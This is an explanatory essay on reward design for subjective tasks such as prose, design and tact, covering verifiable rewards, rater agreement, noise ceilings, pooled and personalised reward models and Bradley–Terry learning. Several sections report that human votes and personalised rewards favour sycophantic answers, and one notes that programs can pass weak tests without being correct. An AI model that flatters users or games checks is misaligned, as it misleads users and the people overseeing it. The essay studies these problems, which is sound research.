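# Reward design for subjective tasks: writing, visual aesthetics, emotional intelligence, voice and proactivity

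## Why some qualities are hard to turn into a reward

Reward design means deciding what score an AI system's output earns during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model improves by trial and error. Reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whatever scores well, so the score has to reflect what people actually want. Such a score is easy to find for a sum or a computer program, but there is no answer key for good prose, an attractive web page, a tactful reply to somebody in distress or a well-judged offer of unrequested help, and experts often disagree about which of two attempts is better.

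### The training loop and the verifiable reward

The training loop has four steps. First, the model being trained, which researchers call the policy, samples several answers to one prompt. A program, a person or another model then scores each answer, and that score is the reward. Next, the algorithm compares the scores. In the common group-relative version, it compares each answer's score with those of the other answers to the same prompt. Finally, it adjusts the model's weights slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with new prompts.

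Suppose the prompt asks for a 200-word condolence letter to a colleague, Anna, whose father Tomas has died. The policy writes sixteen letters, and what it learns depends on who or what scores them. A person can hardly score answers as fast as the policy writes them. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters at the Chinese company Baidu. In each round the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, more than 8,000 in total, and a whole experiment lasted about twelve hours.

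Mathematics and programming can supply scores at that pace through a verifiable reward, meaning a reward that comes from a check with a definite answer: a match with the known solution, say, or a set of tests that a program must pass. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the policy's output splits into a stretch of reasoning and a final answer $y$. A verifier $F$ compares $y$ with the correct answer $y^*$ and returns 1 or 0. Training adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to maximise

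$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[F(y, y^*)],$$

which is the expected share of correct final answers. The reasoning earns nothing by itself, so the policy can settle on whatever line of thought leads to correct answers more often.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei attributes the fast progress in such fields to the gap between solving and checking. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases in advance can widen the gap, because each new attempt then takes almost no effort to check. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality,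 and solutions differ by degree, so they can be ranked. A pass-or-fail check lacks the last property, but averaging over many problems makes up for it. Together, these properties allow many training updates, each carrying a lot of information.

Such checks take more work than it might seem. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer screens, requires every training task to have a check that returns 0 in the starting state and 1 in a finished reference state. It also tests the checks separately, because a check can agree with its reference example without matching the instruction. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that even with a sound check, correct answers may be rare, which leaves the policy searching a huge space with little guidance. It adds that these rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. A program can also pass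 weak tests without being correct, a risk that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats as the method's one remaining failure.

### Unverifiable, subjective, hard to measure

People who say that tact or style "can't be verified" may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A quality is *unverifiable* when there is no quick and easy way to check it. Economists use the word in a related sense. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example of an insurance contract, which can refer to rain because a court can establish whether it rained, but can't refer to whether you felt discouraged. For reinforcement learning, the check must also be quick. The factual accuracy of a long essay is objective, and the evidence may already be available, but as Wei observes, checking every statement can take longer than writing the essay did.

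A quality is *subjective* when competent judges may differ about it without either being mistaken. For example, one designer likes a dense page and another likes an airy one. In *Ending AI Slop*, Castello Branco (2026), who founded Taste Labs, a company that collects expert judgements for AI developers, applies this distinction to reviewers' disagreements. If they disagree about whether a heading lines up with the text below it, there is probably an error to find, but a disagreement about style may be something the data should preserve. How often people disagree has to be measured, and it varies a good deal by task.

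A quality is *hard to measure* when there is a correct answer but finding it takes a lot of time or resources. One example is whether a piece of advice helped someone a month later. Wei's example is a new diet, which can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test.

Some qualities are both subjective and hard to verify, but the two problems are different. An outcome that takes a month to observe can't be verified during a twelve-hour training run. More time and money would fix that, but they wouldn't make two readers' tastes agree. A subjective matter can also include a question that is easy to check, such as which of two letters Anna preferred, once she has said. Gu (2026), a researcher who works on post-training, argues that truly non-verifiable problems are rare. She thinks most are just hard to verify, because the available proxies are noisy or subjective or because the reward is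 spread over a long time.

The condolence letter has all three properties: no program can tell whether it consoles, two mourners may want different letters, and its effect on grief appears over months, if at all. *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families* is the protocol for a randomised trial in French intensive care, which hypothesised that a letter from the physician would reduce relatives' symptoms of anxiety and depression and, later, of post-traumatic stress and complicated grief. *Post-death meeting for relatives of ICU deceased patients* (Dekeyser, Malacrino and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the evidence and reported that no single measure such as a condolence letter had shown a positive effect on these disorders, although relatives accepted it well. A colleague's letter may work differently from a hospital's. Still, a letter can evidently be welcome without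 helping, and a reward based on the reader's first reaction would measure only whether it was welcome.

### Choosing a signal for each part

The letter is easier to score in parts. Code can count the words and check that Tomas's name appears and is spelled correctly, but it can't confirm that the sentence containing the name is true.

Most readers agree about clichés and advice. In *Social Support for the Bereaved*, Lehman, Ellard and Wortman asked 94 bereaved people what had helped and what had not, and the unhelpful things they mentioned most often were advice and encouragement to recover. When the researchers asked 100 other people what they would say to a mourner, most of the answers were of the helpful kind, so the standard seems to be common knowledge. Bereaved parents were also frustrated by unsolicited advice in a study that PsyPost's *Condolences study reveals what not to say when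 consoling the bereaved* (2023) summarises. A language model prompted to mark the letter (called a judge) could plausibly apply rules like these, but it isn't always clear what counts as a cliché. Irish Hospice Foundation's *When someone you care about is bereaved* warns against "life goes on" and recommends simple expressions of sympathy, but ACPA's counselling handout *Social Responses to Grieving* (2011) lists one of the simplest, "I'm sorry for your loss", as a cliché.

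How well warmth and humour work in the letter depends on Anna, since a joke that one reader would treasure could wound another. How much the letter should say about Tomas also depends on her. The ACPA handout lists avoiding the dead person's name as unhelpful, but also lists bringing the person up when the mourner is not comfortable. In *The Case for Unscripted Grief Support*, the grief counsellors at What's Your Grief give up on fixed rules because different people need different things. They write that the standard advice to "just show up" and sit quietly works for some people, but that they could hardly stand it themselves and would want an offer to "hold space" for them only if it were sarcastic.

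| Part of the letter | What settles it | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 words, Tomas's name with the right spelling | A count and a text match | Code |
| No cliché, no advice | Broad agreement among readers | Written criteria and a judge |
| Warmth, humour, how much to say about Tomas | Anna's own preferences | Comparisons by suitable readers, or a simulated Anna |
| Whether it eases her grief | Months of follow-up | A proxy (a measurable stand-in) at best |

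So it is more useful to choose a signal for each part of a condolence letter than to ask whether the whole task is verifiable. Castello Branco makes the same point about design, using a company's brand as her example. Explicit checks can cover the prescribed colours, typefaces and spacing, while human judges assess style and fit. She offers this as a sketch of a training task and reports no results from it. Dividing a task also creates problems. Somebody must decide how much each part counts towards the final score. Once all sixteen letters have the right length, the length check no longer distinguishes them, so the policy learns nothing more from it. A letter can also meet every criterion in the table and still sound formulaic.

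For the parts that no exact check covers, developers have six main sources of reward:

- **Human comparisons.** People see two outputs and choose the better one. Fast Company Middle East's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (2026) describes poets doing this with pairs of machine-written poems. A model trained on many such choices can then score new outputs at the speed the loop needs.
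- **Rubrics.** A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with weights, against which a judge marks each output. "Gives no advice" could be one line of it.
- **Expert examples.** Skilled people supply good work, which the policy imitates or which serves as a standard for its attempts. The design-software company Figma collects examples of "great" and "good" from its own designers.
- **Measured features.** These are countable properties that tend to accompany quality, such as variety in sentence length or the contrast between text and background.
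- **Simulated users.** A language model plays a person with a profile and goals, here Anna, and its reaction to the letter becomes the reward.
- **Real users' behaviour.** Whether people keep a draft, rewrite it or come back the next day is plentiful evidence, though people also come back for flattery.

### The argument that capability follows measurability

"Capability follows measurability" is Castello Branco's phrase. Wei's law is a close relative, and so is the claim of the computer scientist Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, that models improve fastest where they can practise: where an attempt can start afresh, where many attempts are affordable and where some automatic process rewards each one. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

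1. Reinforcement learning can improve almost anything that someone can score.
2. It does so quickly only if the scores are cheap, fast and closely tied to the quality in question.
3. Mathematics and code have scores of that kind; writing, design and tact mostly lack them.
4. Models therefore pull ahead in mathematics and code, and they will catch up elsewhere as people find ways to measure the rest.

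The pattern in the conclusion is real, but the usual examples of it are less clear than they seem. In January 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded that the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2, having put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*. That neglect would have hurt the writing even if good writing were easy to score. Karpathy has also contrasted OpenAI's voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, with a coding model that restructures a whole code base in an hour, and he gives verifiable rewards as one of two reasons for the gap. But Willison, the programmer and blogger who quotes him, notes that the voice mode ran on a much older model.

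The main objection is that a model may get better at something nobody rewarded, for example through pretraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credited larger-scale unsupervised learning (learning from text without scores) with improving the model's pattern recognition and creative insight, and it reported greater "EQ" and more help with writing. Mark Chen of OpenAI told the newsletter Big Technology that the model did better than the company's reasoning models in areas like creative writing, and the reviewer Zvi, in *On GPT-4.5*, tentatively found that it had better taste. But pretraining was not the only change, which weakens the counterexample. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* also describes new alignment techniques that use data from smaller models, and credits them with the improved grasp of nuance and more natural conversation.

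The other route is transfer, where training on tasks with correct answers might improve performance on tasks without them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that his company already sees "substantial generalization" of this kind. He gave no figures, and he said he is still slightly unsure about some tasks, such as writing a novel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, agrees that skills often carry over, though somewhat less well.

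Zhang and colleagues took pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, where the data already recorded which answer was preferable, and rewarded the policy for picking the right one. The policy got better at writing answers as well as choosing them. Across seven benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 3.29 points higher than a version trained with an ordinary learned reward, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.6 points higher. However, two of those benchmarks test instruction-following, and training on choices alone made the policy's answers much shorter, so the team mixed in a small amount of the learned reward. The more important limitation is that the correct choices came from recorded preferences, so people had already measured the quality that the policy learned to judge and then applied in its writing.

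The slogan looks too strong if it means that nothing improves without a measure. Karpathy himself allows that unverifiable skills may emerge through generalisation, "fingers crossed", or through imitation. Developers also shape qualities they can barely measure. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes how laboratories train a model's personality through many small changes that often don't show up on benchmarks, with researchers closely checking the results by eye. The slogan still holds in a weaker sense, because a measure lets developers aim at a quality and repeat what worked instead of waiting to see what emerges.

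Some of the people who make this argument have a commercial interest in it. Taste Labs has raised $18.5 million, Fast Company Middle East reports, and experts on the rival platform Contra can earn roughly $50 to $250 an hour for work that includes judging model outputs. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge supplies the large laboratories, expects models with taste "very soon", while Contra's Ben Huffman thinks they will never have it, but both companies sell expert judgements. Wei and Karpathy argue from how training works, so the general thesis doesn't depend on the vendors, but the claim that expensive expert data is the best way to act on it largely does. Castello Branco recommends a little excellent data over a lot of noisy data without a quantified comparison, and she acknowledges that people working with the leading laboratories do not always learn what a particular batch of data did to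 the model.

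## Whose judgement counts, and how far people agree

Most of these reward sources start from somebody's opinion about which output is better. When opinions differ, a developer needs to find out how much and why, then decide whose opinion the reward should follow.

### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same output. Some agreement happens by chance. Two people who choose between pairs of letters by tossing coins will agree on about half the pairs. If they instead mark single letters as acceptable or not, and each accepts a random 95%, they will agree on about 90.5% of the letters (0.95² + 0.05²).

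Chance-corrected measures take the luck out. Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of judges, is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that the judges actually show and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would arise if the same labels fell on the outputs at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than luck would produce.

In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 designers judged the same 600 pairs of machine-generated app screens. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25. Agreement was 72% on pairs showing forms, but only 54–57% on pairs showing login screens or media players. The panel's level of expertise is unclear. The 2025 paper describes professionals with at least a year's experience, but a follow-up with identical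 statistics, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), describes a group that included students who had taken one introductory course.

Agreement also depends on what the judges have to assess. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers, in two panels of five, to rank graphic designs from four image generators on nine criteria. They report Kendall's tau ($\tau$), which is 1 when two rankings match and averages 0 when they are random. For rankings without ties, two judges order a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs the same way. The designers agreed more about typography than about colour harmony, mainly because one of the two typography criteria, whether the requested text appeared and was correct, was close to a factual check. Tau on that criterion was 0.224 (agreement on 61% of pairs). On typographic craft, such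 as the choice and spacing of fonts, it was 0.119 (56%), hardly higher than the 0.103 (55%) for colour harmony.

### Error, vague instructions and taste

Suppose two raters choose different condolence letters for Anna. One of them may have misread a letter. Or the instructions may have said only "choose the better letter", so one rater judged the style and the other judged how comforting the letters were. Or both may have read carefully and judged the same thing, but only one likes humour in a condolence letter.

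More labels per pair will average out raters' errors, and clearer instructions will resolve disagreements caused by vagueness. Neither will remove differences in taste, and the developer has to record who chose what to preserve them. Asking the same rater to repeat a comparison helps identify errors, because people tend to correct them on a second attempt. But a rater who has interpreted vague instructions in an unusual way will repeat the same choice, as will a rater with unusual taste. The developer can test for vagueness by clarifying the instructions and checking whether agreement rises.

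In the follow-up by Peng and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants went back to 106 pairs on which the group had split 10–10 or 11–9. They kept 92.7% of their choices. They could see their earlier answers and had to justify them, which probably discouraged changes, but the figure still suggests that carelessness was not the main cause of the near-even splits. The reasons they gave suggest that taste played a part. Some preferred light screens and others dark ones, and some preferred simple screens to more complete ones.

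The designers in *TASTE* also flagged anything in an image that the prompt hadn't asked for, and their disagreement here seems to come from the instructions. On more than half of the images, they disagreed only about whether there was no such fault or a minor one. Individual designers marked between 3% and 26% of images as having a major fault. Zhu and colleagues suggest defining the line between "no" and "minor" more tightly.

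They also tested whether the designers fell into camps with incompatible tastes, by counting cycles in the majority vote, where design A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random rankings produce a cycle on 21% of prompts, and the team expected incompatible camps to produce more. All nine criteria produced fewer, so they concluded that the designers share a weak common order with individual noise on top. This is evidence against several evenly matched camps, but it doesn't rule out two. If three of five designers share one order and the other two share the opposite order, the majority vote always matches the three and has no cycles.

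### The ceiling that noise sets

Suppose that each rater matches the majority view 75% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both match it or both depart from it, so their agreement rate is

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625.$$

This is almost exactly the rate in *DesignPref*. A reward model that always predicts the majority view will match a single rater's label 75% of the time. No model given only the outputs can do better, because the outputs don't show when a rater will disagree with the majority.

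An accuracy of 70% on such labels is therefore close to the maximum, and an accuracy of 90% suggests that test data may have leaked into training. The majority vote of five such raters, however, matches the true majority view about 90% of the time, so a model that always predicts the true majority view would score 75% against single labels and about 90% against five-person votes.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach. If a quarter of the pairs had an obvious winner and the rest were toss-ups, two raters would still agree 62.5% of the time, but no model could be expected to match a single rater's labels more than 62.5% of the time.

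Published ceilings can be misleading too. Zhu and colleagues give 0.741 as the ceiling for *TASTE*. This is the average share of the five designers who sided with the majority, and it is inflated because each designer's own vote counts towards that majority. Five people tossing coins would score about 0.69 on the same measure, although the paper gives this chance level as 0.625. The designers agreed about 58% of the time on average, which by the calculation above puts the ceiling for single labels below 70%.

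### What a pooled score rewards

Suppose 60% of raters prefer spare prose, 40% prefer ornate prose, and nobody makes mistakes. The usual reward model (the Bradley–Terry model) gives each text a single score, fitted so that the difference between two texts' scores predicts how often people choose one over the other. Spare prose then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The difference is small because the majority is narrow, but a spare answer always scores higher than an ornate one. Unless something constrains the policy, it will therefore learn to write spare prose for everybody.

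A compromise can do even better than the majority's favourite. Suppose the data contain four drafts, which the two groups would rate out of ten as follows:

| Draft | Spare-prose readers (60%) | Ornate-prose readers (40%) | Average rating | Average win rate against the other drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 60% |
| Ornate | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 40% |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 67% |
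| Weaker balanced | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 33% |

The balanced draft gets the highest pooled score because it has the highest win rate. But it is nobody's favourite, both groups rate it only 4, and most readers would choose the spare draft over it. Its win rate is highest because everyone prefers it to the weaker balanced draft. Without that fourth draft, the spare draft would have a win rate of 60% and the balanced draft 50%. The reward for a style therefore depends partly on which other drafts are in the comparisons.

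Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see, such as who is choosing. With unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores put outputs in the order of their Borda count, a voting rule that amounts to the average win rate:

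$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible outputs and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$.

The same paper shows that some kinds of hidden context do little harm. If the differences between people are independent noise of the same kind for every output, the learned order usually matches the order of average utility (how much people benefit on average). This fits simple errors, but differences of taste depend on the content of the output. In general, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cares. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families.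 Training on the pooled reward makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to the few who need it.

Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the table above, the spare-prose readers could make their favourite win by claiming to prefer the weaker balanced draft to the better one.

### "No agreement, therefore no legitimate reward"

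Results like these might suggest that nobody should train a model on taste at all. The argument would run as follows:

1. A reward is legitimate only if it tracks how good an output really is.
2. If one output really is better than another, competent judges will agree that it is.
3. Competent judges don't agree about prose or design.
4. So no reward for prose or design is legitimate, and training on one just imposes somebody's taste.

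The third premise is too strong. The designers in *TASTE* agreed with each other more than they would by chance on all nine criteria. In the *DesignPref* data, participants agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time when they thought one screen was much better, compared with 66.9% when they saw only a slight difference.

The second premise depends on who counts as competent, which is the subject of David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). *DesignPref* opens with a line from the essay, "Beauty is no quality in things themselves", which Hume presents as a common opinion and then limits. His standard is the joint verdict of critics who have sound sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which one man tastes a hint of leather in a wine and another tastes a hint of iron. The two disagree with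 each other and everybody laughs at them, but both are proved right when someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

So disagreement among the general public doesn't show that there are no right answers. But prose seldom offers independent proof that a critic was right, as the key in the barrel did for Hume's wine tasters, and without such proof good critics are hard to identify except by their verdicts. Hume also accepts that good critics can differ blamelessly because of temperament, age or the customs of their country. In those cases the second premise is false even on his account.

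In the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982, people who know a field independently rate a set of works for creativity. They receive no definition of creativity, and they compare the works with one another instead of with an ideal. The researcher then checks whether the ratings agree. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, by Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), similarly uses a blinded expert panel to decide which signals may enter a reward for web pages. They calculate that measuring an agreement rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 pairs per criterion.

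Judges in such a procedure can disagree a lot even when its reliability is high, because that figure usually describes the panel's average. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ judges has a reliability of $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.25, the reliability is 0.77. A second panel from the same profession would produce similar averages, but one member's ratings would only weakly predict another's.

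The best reply to the argument is to reject its first premise, that an output must be better for everyone or for no one. A reward can depend on the person or audience. Which draft readers of spare prose prefer is a matter of fact, as is which of two letters Anna chooses, even if "this draft is better" is neither true nor false. Disagreement therefore rules out a single reward for everybody, but not all rewards. Someone still has to choose the audience, and can't derive that choice from agreement statistics.

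### Experts and lay readers

The choice of judges can reverse the direction of training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American writing programmes and three AI models to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of writing training and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which.

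When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing and chose the AI text roughly one time in four (an odds ratio of 0.13). The general readers leaned towards the AI text (an odds ratio of 1.82), so a reward based on one group would have pushed the models away from what the other liked. The trained readers also agreed with each other more about quality, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

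The team then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, and both groups then preferred the AI excerpts. The estimated probability of choosing the AI text for its quality was 58% among trained readers and 70% among general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Before fine-tuning, experts preferred human writing by majority vote in 82.7% of comparisons. After fine-tuning, the gap between experts and lay readers fell from 38.7 to 6.7 points. The models in the 2025 study date from 2024, so its findings on the quality of AI prose are dated, but the difference between the two groups of readers is more likely to last.

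The higher agreement among trained readers partly supports Hume, because it suggests that they share a standard. But they may share it because they attended similar programmes. They also wrote the human excerpts, although none of them judged their own. The designers in *TASTE* agreed very little despite their professional experience, so expertise doesn't guarantee a common standard in every field.

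Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, used five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, to look for the reasons behind such differences. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict preferences from 17 measurable features of the text. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, and the other, mostly experts, to the range of themes, sentence rhythm and shifts of feeling. However, the clusters may partly reflect the texts, because lay readers and experts had judged different ones. In one dataset, lay readers compared a small language model with average writers, while in another, critics compared chatbots with stories from *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same kind of excerpts.

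### What a large crowd rewards

A much larger study, *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 51 models and 50,769 decisive votes from a pool of 23,707 people in Britain and the United States. Prolific, which runs the study, recruits people for research and so has an interest in human evaluation. Each participant talked to two anonymous models and compared them. Language models then scored the conversations for features such as flattery and whether the user achieved their goal.

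This crowd chose better than the usual complaints suggest. For every win by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering, there were 2.49 wins by a more effective answer that was neither. Longer answers were slightly less likely to win. Prolific says that age, country, education and ethnicity account for about 1% of the differences in how people judge, though the specific measurement it describes is how much people wrote in optional comments. Small differences can still add up across a population, and some models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other.

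Flattery is the exception, and pooling the votes exaggerates its benefit. Across all votes, each standard deviation of extra sycophancy raised an answer's odds of winning by 33%, but by only 12% after Prolific controlled for the overall strength of the two models. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the larger effect. For the gap to run in this direction, the more sycophantic models must tend to win for other reasons. Prolific attributes the gap to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that seems backwards, because if sycophantic models were weaker, pooling would hide part of the benefit of flattery.

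In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a similarly modest preference for agreeable answers in three other collections of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin depended heavily on the source of the votes. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the open website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study diverse values, the margin was −2.3 points.

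Prolific also tried to predict which answer a person would choose, with an accuracy of at most 66%. The company hasn't yet asked people to repeat their comparisons, so although this looks like a noise ceiling, the wrong predictions could reflect error, taste or something that its predictors missed. Adding a person's earlier reasoning improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. In *DesignPref*, by contrast, a model trained on one designer's labels predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on 20 times as many pooled labels. One likely reason is that each designer had judged 600 pairs, whereas only about a tenth of Prolific's raters had made at least five comparisons.

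### Rewards that keep the differences

A distributional reward model gives each output a range of scores instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one version that predicts an average and a spread, and another that predicts a probability for each of several score levels. They tested both on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models had no information about which criterion each rater had used. Differences between outputs explained 0.89 of the variation in scores with helpfulness data only and 0.77 with harmlessness data only, but 0.53 with the mixture. The drop showed that the ratings depended on information missing from the models' input.

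The team then used the bottom of each range as the score, which penalises outputs that divide people. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the cautious version of the second model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution makes sense for safety but has a drawback for style. In the table of four drafts, some readers give the spare and ornate drafts a 2, while nobody rates the balanced draft below 4, so a cautious reward would score that compromise highest.

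A personalised reward model gives each person a separate score. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), everybody shares a small set of reward functions $V_1, \dots, V_K$, and person $n$ has a weight for each:

$$r_n(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk} V_k(x).$$

A reader's taste can be modelled as a weighted mixture of reward functions. One function might favour spare prose and another ornate prose, so learning a new reader's taste only requires estimating a few weights. Peng and colleagues similarly treat a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users and estimate the weights from eight comparisons. In a test with 12 new people, participants preferred the resulting screens to those based on general design guidelines and to those based on their own written descriptions of what they liked.

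*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes several ways developers can use a personal reward. They can train a separate policy for each user, or only a small add-on to a shared policy. They can also leave the policy unchanged and use the reward to steer the policy as it writes, or to pick the best of several finished answers.

It is uncertain how well personalised rewards work beyond such tests. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that met a particular user's criteria. The best general model scored 75.94%, while models fine-tuned for personalisation scored about 49% to 68%. But the benchmark has only one query per user, so the personalised models had little chance to learn any user's taste.

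The more serious problem is that a reward fitted to one person's approval can reinforce that person's mistakes. If Anna rates answers highly whenever they agree with her, her personal reward will favour agreement even when she is wrong. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on a user's past feedback may overfit to earlier judgements and amplify extreme preferences, and that narrow feedback makes the reward easier to exploit.

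The closest studies measure the effect of personal information in the prompt rather than in the reward. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, by 6.97 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in every model. Training on a person's approval could plausibly increase agreement further, because it would change the policy itself.

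*One Adapts to Any* suggests, as one remedy, combining the personal reward with a shared safety model that filters unsafe outputs. Splitting the reward this way could also protect accuracy if the personal part covered only matters of taste, such as the humour in Anna's letter.

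## Learning a reward from comparisons

Whether a reward serves one reader or many, it usually starts with people choosing between two outputs. Scores out of ten are less reliable because people use the scale differently. Suppose a generous rater would give two condolence letters 8 and 7, and a strict rater would give the same letters 5 and 4. They agree about which letter is better, but if the generous rater sees only the worse letter and the strict rater sees only the better one, the worse letter gets the higher score, 7 to 5. Comparisons avoid this problem because each rater holds both letters to the same standard, but they don't record how much better the chosen letter was.

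Comparisons also suit outputs of similar quality. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, argues that people and models are usually more reliable at picking the better of two similar images than at giving each a well-calibrated score.

### The Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model (1952), which turns such choices back into scores, the chance that output $A$ beats output $B$ depends only on the gap between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

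$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding 100 to every score would change none of these predictions, so the scale has no zero point that separates good outputs from bad ones.

To learn the scores, a developer trains a network on pairs with recorded choices. Training minimises the loss

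$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Choices that the network failed to predict change it most. If it scores the chosen letter one point higher than the rejected letter, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen letter one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the gap between the scores is almost three times as strong.

The model uses one reward scale for everyone. Suppose Anna chooses a humorous letter over a plain one nine times in ten, while her brother chooses the plain one nine times in ten. If we fit the model to each person's choices separately, the reward gaps are about 2.2 in opposite directions. If we pool their choices, the gap is zero, and the model predicts that each of them is equally likely to choose either letter.

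It also assumes that preferences never run in a circle. Imagine a reader who compares letters on warmth, detail and brevity, and picks whichever letter wins on two of the three:

| | Warmth | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Letter B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Letter C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

If a reader always prefers letter A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, because $r_A$ would have to be higher than itself. The model's best fit gives all three letters the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either letter winning in each pair, even though the reader always makes the same choice.

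### Three kinds of comparison machine

The network just described is a scalar reward model. It scores each output separately with a single number, so we compare two outputs by subtracting their scores. These comparisons can't form a cycle or depend on which output comes first. The model produces no explanation of its scores.

A prompted judge receives both outputs together with instructions for comparing them. It needs no special training, and a developer can change its standards by rewriting the prompt. But its verdict can depend on the order of the outputs. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, favoured the first of two texts about 60% of the time.

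A generative reward model is a language model trained on human choices to write a critique before it gives its verdict. This takes more computation than a scalar model, which outputs only a score, but developers can sample several critiques and take a majority vote. Voting over eight critiques raised the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' generative model on one set of creative-writing comparisons from 57.5% to 59.2%. Their scalar model reached 64.7% on the same set, after training on about twenty times as many comparisons.

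### Training a generative reward model

Jia and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to judge Chinese writing. They proceeded in four steps:

1. **Selecting the pairs.** They began with about 30,000 human comparisons of written texts. A scalar model rescored them, and the team kept about 10,000 pairs in which the chosen text scored well and was clearly ahead.
2. **Designing the prompt.** The prompt supplies general principles of good writing. It asks the model to add principles for the particular request, criticise both texts and give each a score from 0 to 10.
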